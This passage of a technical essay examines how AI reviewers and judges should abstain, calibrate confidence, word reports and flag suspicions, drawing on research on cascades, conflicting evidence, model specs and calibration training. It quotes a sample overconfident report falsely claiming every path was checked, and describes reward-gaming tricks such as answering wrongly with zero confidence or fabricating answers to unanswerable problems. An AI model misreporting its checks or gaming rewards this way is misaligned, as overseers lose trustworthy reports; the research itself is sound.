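The test is hard to pass with a small sample. A reviewer with a perfect record needs at least 22 past verdicts to pass at a 10% error rate, 45 at 5% and 230 at 1%. The payment reviewer has a record of 40 hunches, ten of which were wrong. Even if all 40 had been right, they would be too few to establish a 5% error rate.

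Jung and colleagues then arrange several judges in a cascade. The cheapest judge sees every case and sends those where its confidence is below its threshold to a stronger judge, which does the same. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. The researchers set each judge's threshold using only labelled cases that the earlier judges would have passed on, since those are the cases it will see. They also divide the permitted 10% chance of failure among the judges, so that the whole cascade has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the target error rate.

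They tested this on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, which are all old models now. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time randomly splitting the cases into labelled and new ones.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo when its confidence was at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
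| GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold that just met the target on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| The cascade, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods covered nearly the same share of cases, but without the upper bound, the overseer missed the target more than half the time.

A cascade can also save money, depending on how the judges estimate confidence. With five simulated people per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every chatbot comparison. With one simulated person and a lower target of 80% agreement, it cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 and covered 77.6% of the comparisons.

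The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by labelling answers from some chatbots and then judging answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with somewhat lower coverage. Moving from ordinary code changes to payment retries could be a much larger shift, so this result is weak evidence that the cascade would meet its target there.

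### A looser guarantee with more coverage

Badshah and colleagues' method, SCOPE, uses labelled cases to test possible thresholds for accepting a verdict. With a 10% target error rate, each right verdict above a threshold adds 0.1 to that threshold's balance and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. A threshold passes if its final balance is at least 1. SCOPE uses the passing threshold that accepts the most verdicts, and abstains on everything if none passes.

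If 100 verdicts are above the threshold and nine are wrong, the balance is 9.1 − 8.1 = 1, which is just enough. Jung and colleagues would allow only five errors there. SCOPE allows more because its guarantee is weaker. If many overseers each drew their own labelled cases and used SCOPE, errors would average at most 10% of accepted verdicts, but any one overseer's threshold could still have a true error rate above 10%. Jung and colleagues limit the chance of this.

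SCOPE's average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% on all three datasets. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. An overseer who will calibrate many reviewers may reasonably prefer SCOPE, but one who will set a single threshold for payment code should probably accept lower coverage to get the stronger guarantee.

SCOPE assumes that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. Programmers can break this assumption unintentionally, for example by learning which style of change gets approved and writing more changes in that style.

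### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same researchers, gives the judge a second try before it abstains. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is right. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the judge abstains.

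With a permitted error rate of 20%, this raised the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. On HotpotQA, where each answer requires several facts, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. Asking the judge to reconsider without new evidence raised HotpotQA coverage only to 7%.

Some of the improvement came from changing the prompt, though. When the researchers used the search prompt but left the space for results empty, coverage on HotpotQA still reached 57%. Searching also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, mostly where the results were conflicting or only partly relevant.

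The guarantee behind these figures holds for any pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the researchers tried a great many pairs on the labelled cases and kept the one with the highest coverage. With so many attempts, some pair may pass by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

A version that fully corrects for the search cut coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. Coverage on easier datasets fell little or not at all. The researchers argue that this correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. The uncorrected version stayed within its average error targets in every test. It may well be safe to use, but an overseer shouldn't describe it as proven.

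The web also changes after calibration. When the researchers repeated their searches three months later, many results were different, but the error rate stayed below the target. A new judge model or a new source of answers would still require fresh calibration.

### What a low average error rate leaves out

All these guarantees apply to accepted verdicts as a group, so they don't show that any one verdict is justified, or even likely to be right.

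Suppose a reviewer approves 100 changes. Ninety are routine, each with a 99% chance of being sound, and ten are payment retries, each with a 60% chance. We should expect 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 flawed changes, so the group meets a 5% target. But Chow's rule requires every approval to have a p of at least 0.95, so all ten payment retries should have gone to an engineer. Approving them has an expected loss of 80 units, compared with 10 for referring them. The 5% target permits these approvals because it applies to the group as a whole, so the low error rate on routine changes offsets the high one on payment retries.

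The overseer can reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for payment code, if there are enough labelled payment cases. It should also set separate thresholds for approvals and rejections, because a single error rate gives wrong approvals and wrong rejections equal weight. In our example, a wrong approval has a loss of 20 and a wrong rejection has a loss of 4.

The labels also limit the guarantee. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with people, who can all miss the same flaw. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer, so that model's mistakes affect the measured error rate.

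### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

Confidence thresholds also miss cases where a reviewer is confident but shouldn't choose a side. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges factual claims with evidence collected by human annotators. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient, or was conflicting. The dataset labels 150 of the claims as having conflicting evidence and 35 as having insufficient evidence.

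| Judge | Chose a side when evidence conflicted | Chose a side when evidence was insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

The prompt had included instructions on when to answer "conflicting", a warning not to turn a mixed case into a refutation, and three worked examples. When Xu only named and briefly defined the four answers, the judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

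One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

That panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it rightly chose one on clear evidence. More than half of the wrong choices had a confidence of at least 0.90. A confidence threshold calibrated on labelled cases can still keep the average error rate down if those cases include enough conflicting claims, but only by discarding many good verdicts too.

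Xu then tested whether the judges had failed to notice the conflict. In a new conversation that didn't mention the earlier verdict, each judge read the same claim and evidence and had to say whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, quoting a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. In cases where they had correctly chosen a side, Terra reported a conflict only 8% of the time and Sonnet only 12%.

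The test was unreliable for the other two judges, which often failed to report a conflict even on claims they had themselves labelled conflicting, so Xu excluded them. The result also shows only that the remaining judges could recognise the conflict when asked directly, not that they had noticed it when they gave their verdicts.

Some of the choices counted as wrong may have been right. Xu asked two people to label 20 of the claims independently. One found conflicting evidence in three claims, and the other found it in two different claims. If people disagree this much about what counts as a conflict, the exact percentages don't mean much. The difference between the strong and the plain prompt is more informative, because both were scored on the same claims and labels.

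Xu also found that gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 22% of claims when it ran on a different hosting service with the same prompt and settings. An overseer who changes hosts should therefore recalibrate, even if the model's name stays the same.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

An abstention can mean that the reviewer lacks evidence or that its evidence conflicts, and the overseer should respond differently to each. If evidence is missing, the overseer should arrange another search or find someone with better access. When the evidence conflicts, the overseer should find someone who can decide which evidence to trust, or narrow the claim. For example, the reviewer may be able to reach a clear verdict on "Face masks don't cause hypoxia in healthy people" even if it can't on "Face masks don't cause hypoxia."

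Xu argues that more retrieval can't fix a wrong choice on conflicting evidence, because the judge had already seen both sides. The judge didn't err for lack of evidence, but further facts can sometimes resolve the conflict. Xu built a second set of conflicting claims from Wikipedia passages before and after an edit, and the dates of the passages would probably settle some of these conflicts.

The payment reviewer lacks evidence because it hasn't seen which routine handles a late answer. Suppose instead that it finds two configuration files, one naming a routine that cancels duplicate charges and the other naming a routine that doesn't. Searching for a third file could add to the confusion, so the reviewer should send both files to an engineer who knows which one the live system uses.

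A single confidence score can't distinguish insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence. At p = 0.5 the reviewer may have found nothing, or strong evidence on both sides. Separate answers for "insufficient" and "conflicting" let the overseer send each case to the right place. The older panel was fairly good at telling the two apart when it declined to choose a side. It labelled 77% of the conflicting claims "conflicting" and only 4% "insufficient".

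### When a verdict may stand without reasons

If a reviewer's hunches are well calibrated and its confidence in one of them is above the cut-off, Chow's rule would let the verdict stand without reasons. Whether the overseer should allow this depends on what the verdict is for. Xu distinguishes producing a verdict from having the authority to commit the system to it. A reviewer can always tell the overseer which way it leans, and the overseer can decide separately whether to act on that.

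Reasons matter least when nobody uses the individual verdicts. If researchers compare two models on 10,000 answers, they mainly need to know how often the reviewer is wrong and whether it favours one of the models. Training needs more care, because repeatedly and wrongly rejecting one kind of work can do harm even when the overall error rate is low.

For code changes that are easy to undo, approval without reasons seems acceptable if the reviewer has a good record on similar unsupported approvals and someone keeps checking a sample of them. The payment change doesn't qualify because customers could be charged twice before anyone notices, and the reviewer has been right on three of its five hunches about payment changes.

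Fact-checking labels often describe the evidence as well as the claim. In Xu's task, "supports" means the evidence consistently supports the claim. A reviewer that is 99% sure of a claim from memory but has found no supporting evidence would be wrong to use that label, even if the claim is true. It could report "probably true, insufficient evidence" instead.

In mathematics, a reviewer may be nearly certain that a theorem is true and still have no grounds for accepting the proof, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof. A hunch that the proof works is useful for deciding which submissions to read first. But when a journal accepts a proof, other mathematicians assume that someone has followed the argument, so even a well-calibrated hunch doesn't justify acceptance.

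People whose work gets rejected have the strongest claim to a reason. Even if the reviewer is right 99% of the time, a student whose correct solution gets a low mark needs to know the supposed error to contest it. An unsupported suspicion should therefore lead to a second look before it affects anyone's mark.

Requiring an AI reviewer to justify its verdicts means setting aside some correct ones. Referral recovers most of these but takes someone's time, so the requirement is easiest to defend where referrals need little of it. Where nobody is available to take a referral and delay also does harm, an overseer may have to act only on the probability that the verdict is right.

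### Abstaining too often

A reviewer that never gives a verdict avoids false acceptances but isn't useful. The 930 approvals in the earlier example illustrate the drawback of excessive caution. Thirty of the approved changes were flawed, including 24 of the 150 that the reviewer had approved without checkable reasons. Assume again that engineers catch every flaw and that each check costs 1.

| Policy | Checks | Cost of missed flaws | Total |
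|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 930 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Refer all 930 | 930 | 0 | 930 |
| Refer the 150 unsupported approvals | 150 | 120 | 270 |

Referring everything costs more than approving everything. Only the policy that separates supported from unsupported approvals saves money.

Trying to stop reviewers from choosing a side when the evidence conflicts can also make them abstain too often. Xu had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more claims where the evidence was clear. gpt-oss-120b wrongly chose a side on 14 fewer claims and made no more false reports of conflict than before.

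Xu found a similar trade-off in the older panel. In nearly half of the cases where the panel wrongly chose a side, one of its three judges had declined to choose but was outvoted. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the outcome cut the panel's wrong choices on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but reduced its accuracy on clear claims from 78% to 67%. An overseer could instead treat a single "conflicting" vote as grounds for a referral, if someone has time to review the claim.

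To find out whether a reviewer abstains too often, the overseer should record which way it leaned each time it abstained and have engineers settle a random sample of those cases. If more than 95% of the changes it leaned towards approving turn out to be sound, referring them isn't worthwhile and the threshold is too strict. If the engineers settled most cases by opening a file that the reviewer could have opened, the reviewer should have kept looking. The payment reviewer's abstention is easier to justify, because it can't see the live configuration.

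## Wording the report and flagging a suspicion

The payment reviewer has decided to refer the change to an engineer and must now write a report. An engineer with access to the live configuration could settle the question in a few minutes if the report makes clear what to look up.

### Three reports on the same change

An overconfident reviewer might write:

> I approve this change. It safely retries charges that time out. I checked every path and all tests pass. If the bank answers late, the routine cancels the duplicate charge, so no customer pays twice.

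The engineer can either accept this or review the whole change again. The claim about the late-answer routine is specific enough to check, but nothing distinguishes it from the other claims, so the engineer has no reason to pick it out. Even if the routine does cancel the duplicate charge, the report still contains a falsehood, because the reviewer didn't check every path.

An evasive reviewer might write:

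> The change seems broadly reasonable, but payment retries can be complex and their behaviour may depend on configuration. The team may want to review it further before merging.

All of this is true, but it would be true of almost any change to payment code. The engineer has to repeat the review without knowing which parts the reviewer has already covered. The overseer can't learn from the outcome either. The reviewer mentioned retries but also called the change reasonable, so nobody can count the report as right or wrong, whether or not customers pay twice.

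A good report might look like this:

> Could someone with access check which routine the live configuration names for late answers from the bank, and whether it cancels the duplicate charge? If it doesn't, some customers will pay twice. The check should take a few minutes. I lean towards approving the change, and I put the probability that it is sound at 70%, based on my record with similar changes when I had no reason to give. I checked the ordinary path and the paths where the second attempt succeeds or fails for good. The tests pass, but none of them covers a late answer. I could not trace the branch for late answers through the configuration, so I have not checked it, and I found no reason to believe it is safe.

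The engineer can act on the first paragraph without reading the rest. A program can read the probability and hold the change until someone replies. Once the engineer has the answer, the overseer can score the reviewer's leaning as right or wrong and add the result to its record. If the next reader is another AI model, the overseer can pass on only the request, since Brown and colleagues found that judges often abandon correct verdicts when told of an opposing one.

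The most useful parts of the report describe what the reviewer did and didn't do. Hedged wording alone barely helped readers in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The 70% figure also needs its source beside it, because readers might otherwise think it came from an analysis of this change. If new checks had since raised the figure, the report would list them too.

A longer report might earn the reviewer higher marks without being better, so an overseer who rewards only thoroughness will probably get padding. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors planted bugs in code and rated AI-written critiques of it from 1 to 7. Two ratings covered whether a critique found the planted bug and whether it missed any serious problem. A model could usually raise both by writing a long critique that covered many points, so the contractors also rated whether critiques contained invented bugs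 or trivial complaints.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, and asks that its visible reasoning reflect the reasoning behind its behaviour. Anthropic also treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

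These rules exclude the overconfident report, which expresses certainty the reviewer lacks and gives a reason it never had. They also exclude the evasive report if the reviewer was vague to avoid blame. An overseer can't observe that motive, but it can check whether the reviewer's log contains anything more specific than its report.

The rule about reasoning is harder to follow, because a reviewer often doesn't know what led it to a verdict. It can at least avoid claiming a reason it didn't use. If it leaned towards approval first and noticed the retry limit later, it can say that it found the limit afterwards.

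The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) counts it as lying to make intentionally untrue statements or to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. By the second standard, a reviewer that knows it couldn't trace a branch and deliberately reports only "approved" is lying, even if the change is sound. The Spec also asks models to be open about their knowledge, confidence and actions. When the details are long, models should summarise the key points first and offer the rest on request.

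One example in the Spec resembles the three reports on the payment change. A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication, rather than guess that it looks like ibuprofen or simply reply that it can't answer.

Two other examples concern answers that a model can't justify, in this case MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a standard program computes from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it. OpenAI accepts the correct hash with no explanation, or a recommendation to use a proper tool followed by the hash from memory. For "gremlin", whose hash the model hasn't memorised, the model should recommend the tool and not guess. A wrong guess is a violation even if it starts with "I believe", though a less serious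 one than an unqualified wrong guess.

The payment reviewer's suspicion is much less reliable than a memorised hash but much more reliable than a guess at an unknown hash. These examples suggest that the reviewer should at least name the check that would settle the matter, but they leave open whether it should also report its suspicion.

The Spec's ranking of outcomes doesn't settle whether the reviewer should state its leaning either. From best to worst, it lists a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a hedged right leaning is worth 1, no leaning is worth 0 and a hedged wrong leaning is worth −1. If the leaning has a 70% chance of being right, stating it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the reviewer should state it. If a wrong leaning is worth −3, perhaps because a hurried engineer will merge the change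 without checking, the average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and the reviewer should leave it out. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking. In either case, the reviewer should report the branch it couldn't trace.

By default, the Spec asks models to express uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think", and to give percentages only when a user or developer explicitly asks for them. An overseer who wants a probability should therefore ask for one in the report form.

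A form that accepts only "approve" or "reject" can also create a conflict between rules. Context alone can override the guidance on uncertainty, and such a form might count as that context. But the form gives the reviewer nowhere to mention the untraced branch, and leaving it out could amount to lying by omission. Users and developers can override the rule against lying only with explicit instructions. The overseer can prevent this conflict by adding a third option or a comment field.

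OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The October version also dropped much of the detailed style guidance.

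Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a good guide to what OpenAI wants. He also criticised many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which the model is probably right but can't justify its answer would be more useful to a reviewer.

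Models don't always follow these rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering every policy section of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have raised its own score. The conversations were mostly simple, everyday requests and didn't include agents carrying out tasks, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a code reviewer would admit to a gap in its justification.

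### When a suspicion is worth raising

Both developers' rules forbid the reviewer to hide an important gap, but they don't specify how likely a flaw must be before it is worth an engineer's time. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for this. They want their code reviewer to report findings that score highly on

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Catching a flaw prevents the harm it would have done. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary fix or some loss of trust in the reviewer, in addition to the time spent checking.

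Suppose that catching the flaw saves 10, checking costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2. If s is the probability that the suspicion is right, the score is

10s − 1 − 2 × (1 − s) = 12s − 3,

which is positive when s is above 25%. In general, a suspicion is worth raising when s is greater than

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

| Suspicion | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Raise it above |
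|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact location | 10 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Approximate location | 10 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| No location | 10 | 5 | 2 | 58% |
| Serious flaw, quick check | 100 | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| Serious flaw, no location | 100 | 5 | 2 | 7% |

A reviewer that can't identify the faulty line can still make its suspicion easier to check by saying roughly where the error might be. In Mittal and Arike's tests, when a judge reported an error in an altered solution, the step it named was usually within two steps of the actual error. A reviewer with 35% confidence could therefore have reason to report "I suspect a rounding error somewhere near the end of the refund function, but I found no input that triggers it", but not "Something about this change seems wrong".

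The formula assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If an engineer would confirm only half of the real flaws, the rest would look like false alarms, and the thresholds would double. A suspicion with an exact location would need a probability of 50% instead of 25%. One with no location would need 117% instead of the 58% in the table, so it would be worth raising only if the flaw were more serious. A vague suspicion is also probably harder to confirm, so the 58% may be too low.

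On the earlier figures for the payment change, an engineer's check counts as a loss of 1 unit and a double-charging fault as a loss of 20. If a false alarm also counts as a loss of 1 unit, the threshold for raising a problem is (1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1), or about 10%. The reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the change is flawed, so it should raise the problem even though it leans towards approval. It should still do so even if further checks cut that chance to 13%.

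Careful wording can reduce the harm from a false alarm. If the reviewer claims that the change charges customers twice and turns out to be wrong, the programmer will trust its next claim less. If the reviewer instead asks which routine handles a late answer, and that routine turns out to be safe, the reviewer hasn't claimed anything false. But the programmer spends the same time checking either way, so some doubts aren't worth raising even as questions.

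### False alarms and suppressed warnings

A reviewer's recall is the share of real flaws it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are right. OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision because, as Trębacz and colleagues argue, people bypass a slow or noisy tool. A reviewer with slightly lower recall can catch more flaws in practice if programmers keep reading its comments.

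OpenAI can adjust the balance between recall and precision through the reviewer's instructions. When Trębacz and colleagues asked GPT-5 for every possible issue, recall was high but precision suffered. When they asked only for serious bugs that the programmer would certainly want to fix, precision was high but recall suffered. Teams can also put their own guidelines in a file in the repository, so a payments team could ask for more warnings than a team that writes internal tools.

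Giving the reviewer more time to think can also improve precision. Trębacz and colleagues varied the thinking budget on a set of flaws people had already confirmed. With a small budget, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious flaws, and more thinking mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. Performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. The test couldn't show whether any new issues the reviewer raised with more time were real.

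By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely in the cloud. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

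These figures suggest that many of the comments were useful, but they don't measure precision directly. A programmer may change sound code just to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a comment about a real flaw. People who found the tool too noisy may have stopped using it, and so stopped leaving reactions.

Even if we treat 53% as the average chance that a comment is right, it doesn't show where the threshold should be. Some comments will be nearly certain and others much weaker, so a threshold of 25% could still give an average of 53%.

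Reporting weak suspicions can reduce the number of flaws engineers find if false alarms lead them to check fewer warnings. Suppose a reviewer has 100 suspicions, of which 20 have a 60% chance of being right and 80 have a 10% chance. If it reports only the 20 stronger ones and engineers check them all, they find 12 flaws on average. If it reports all 100 and engineers check them all, they find 20. But if the false alarms lead engineers to check only half of the 100 warnings, chosen at random, they find 10, fewer than the 12 they would find from the stronger suspicions alone.

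The reviewer can avoid some of this loss by listing its stronger suspicions first and putting the others in a separate file. Engineers can then check the 20 stronger suspicions and look at the rest when they have time. This works only if the separate file doesn't interrupt anyone.

For ordinary bugs, OpenAI's preference for precision seems right. With the first set of values in the table, raising a suspicion with a 10% chance of being right loses 1.8 units on average. If the flaw would do 100 units of harm, raising the same suspicion gains 7.2 units on average. The reviewer should therefore be much more willing to raise a weak suspicion about lost data or repeated charges than about a badly aligned button.

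But at a threshold of 3%, engineers would have to check about 34 warnings for each real flaw, and a long run of false alarms would probably make them stop reading. The formula doesn't account for this because it gives every false alarm the same weight. Raising that weight from 2 to 20 would raise the threshold for a serious flaw with a quick check from 3% to 17.5%. An overseer should reserve the lowest thresholds for a few kinds of serious flaw and automate the checks where possible, so that engineers don't have to work through the false alarms themselves.

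Suppressed warnings are harder to study than false alarms because nobody sees them. Trębacz and colleagues report an encouraging drop in merged pull requests that need later bug fixes, but this doesn't show how many real flaws the reviewer suspected and left out. The overseer can estimate this number by having the reviewer log every suspicion it suppresses, with its probability, and asking engineers to check a random sample. If suspicions it rates at 10% are right 30% of the time, some of them should have been in the report.

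A log also lets the overseer combine weak suspicions. If three changes each have an independent 20% chance of containing a flaw, there is a 49% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.8³). When all three involve the same payment routine, one engineer may be able to check them together with little more work than checking one would take.

The overseer should also tell programmers where the threshold is. If the reviewer leaves out suspicions below 25%, a line such as "I list only problems that I think are at least 25% likely" is enough to keep programmers from assuming that an empty list means the reviewer had no doubts. The reviewer should still list the parts of the change it couldn't check.

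## Training and testing reviewers for this behaviour

In the good report, the payment reviewer admits that it couldn't trace one branch and gives an uncertain verdict. A model is unlikely to learn to write such reports if its developers reward it only for right answers, because admitting doubt then adds nothing to its reward.

### What accuracy scoring rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess might gain a point and can't lose one, so a student or model scored this way should always guess, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fair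 answer containing invented facts. *Nature* published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. For the payment change, the cut-off for approval was 0.95, so the penalty is 19 points. With a 0.87 chance of being right, approving would score 0.87 − 0.13 × 19 = −1.6 on average, so the reviewer should decline to give a verdict. If t were 0.75, the penalty would be 3 points and approving would score 0.48 on average.

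Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt these penalties. A separate test of honesty would have little influence if all the main tests still rewarded guessing.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Penalties of this kind teach a reviewer when to give a verdict, but the overseer may also want a probability. The Brier score rewards an accurate one. If a verdict has probability p of being right and the reviewer states q, the average cost is

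p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The reviewer can't change the first term by stating a different confidence, and the second is zero only when q = p. At p = 0.87:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier cost | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.142 | 87% |
| 0.87 | 0.113 | 87% |
| 1.00 | 0.130 | 87% |

All three reviewers get the same score for accuracy. The reviewer that states its confidence accurately gets the best Brier score, but claiming certainty worsens the score by only 0.017, so a model may need many examples to learn the difference.

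The Brier score is dangerous as the only reward. A model answering open questions can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = right − (q − right)²,

where "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With accurate confidence, the average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

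They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA questions that each depend on two paragraphs. They replaced none, one or both of those paragraphs with irrelevant ones, so the model often lacked a decisive fact, as the payment reviewer does. After training on accuracy alone, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. With the combined reward it was 0.03, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69. Prompting the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

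The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six other datasets, ECE averaged 0.21, better than the untrained model's 0.40 but still poor. A reviewer trained this way on ordinary code could be badly calibrated on payment retries.

The balance between the two parts of the reward also matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a smaller Qwen model on a similar version of HotpotQA with several rewards. These are its accuracies afterwards:

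| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the Brier penalty doubled, the average reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p × (1 − p) = p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model can instead get 0 by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. As expected, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions.

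A reviewer that can only approve or reject has little use for the trick of giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, because it would have to know the right verdict to be sure of picking the wrong one. But a reviewer that has to name the faulty line could do this by naming a blank line.

Developers can also penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is 0.87, overstating it by 0.10 lowers the average reward by 0.091, while understating it by 0.10 lowers it by 0.026. This reward might suit payment code, where a wrong approval does the most harm. But on the easy problems in a maths set, the model trained with it got only 33% right, compared with 53% after training on right answers alone.

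Later work also uses the confidence that models express while reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines it with the confidence in the final answer.

A well-calibrated reviewer can provide useful training rewards even if it gives no reasons. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their decision model's probabilities as rewards to train a small model on maths problems. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised it by less than a point. When they trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the answer key gave a slightly higher score (75.3% compared with 74.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. The decision model was overconfident on those problems.

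### Training a model to abstain

A model can notice that something is missing and answer anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, give the example of a problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem says the call costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute but omits the rate for the first 16. Reasoning models often point this out in their reasoning, then assume a rate and state an exact price. Even when Qwen3-4B had explicitly noticed a missing premise, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time. The payment reviewer would make the same mistake if it noticed the untraced branch and then approved the change as though it had traced that branch.

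Li and Gu used two copies of the model to train it on that one problem. One copy had a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if it wasn't. The other saw only the problem and wrote 32 attempts. At each token of these attempts, training moved the second copy's probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. They repeated this ten times, without telling the model that the problem had no answer. They then tested the trained model on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

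| Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions: right answers | Unanswerable questions: abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |

Compared with simply giving the instruction, training on the payphone problem lowers scores by 3.2 points on answerable questions and raises them by 11.3 points on unanswerable ones. If every question counts equally, training is better only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. A reviewer that rarely lacks evidence may need only the instruction.

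The choice of training problem also matters. Some other single problems worked nearly as well as the payphone one, but two gave almost no improvement. The smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion parameters, abstained correctly less often after this training than with the instruction alone. A missing price in a two-sentence problem is much easier to notice than a missing setting in a large program.

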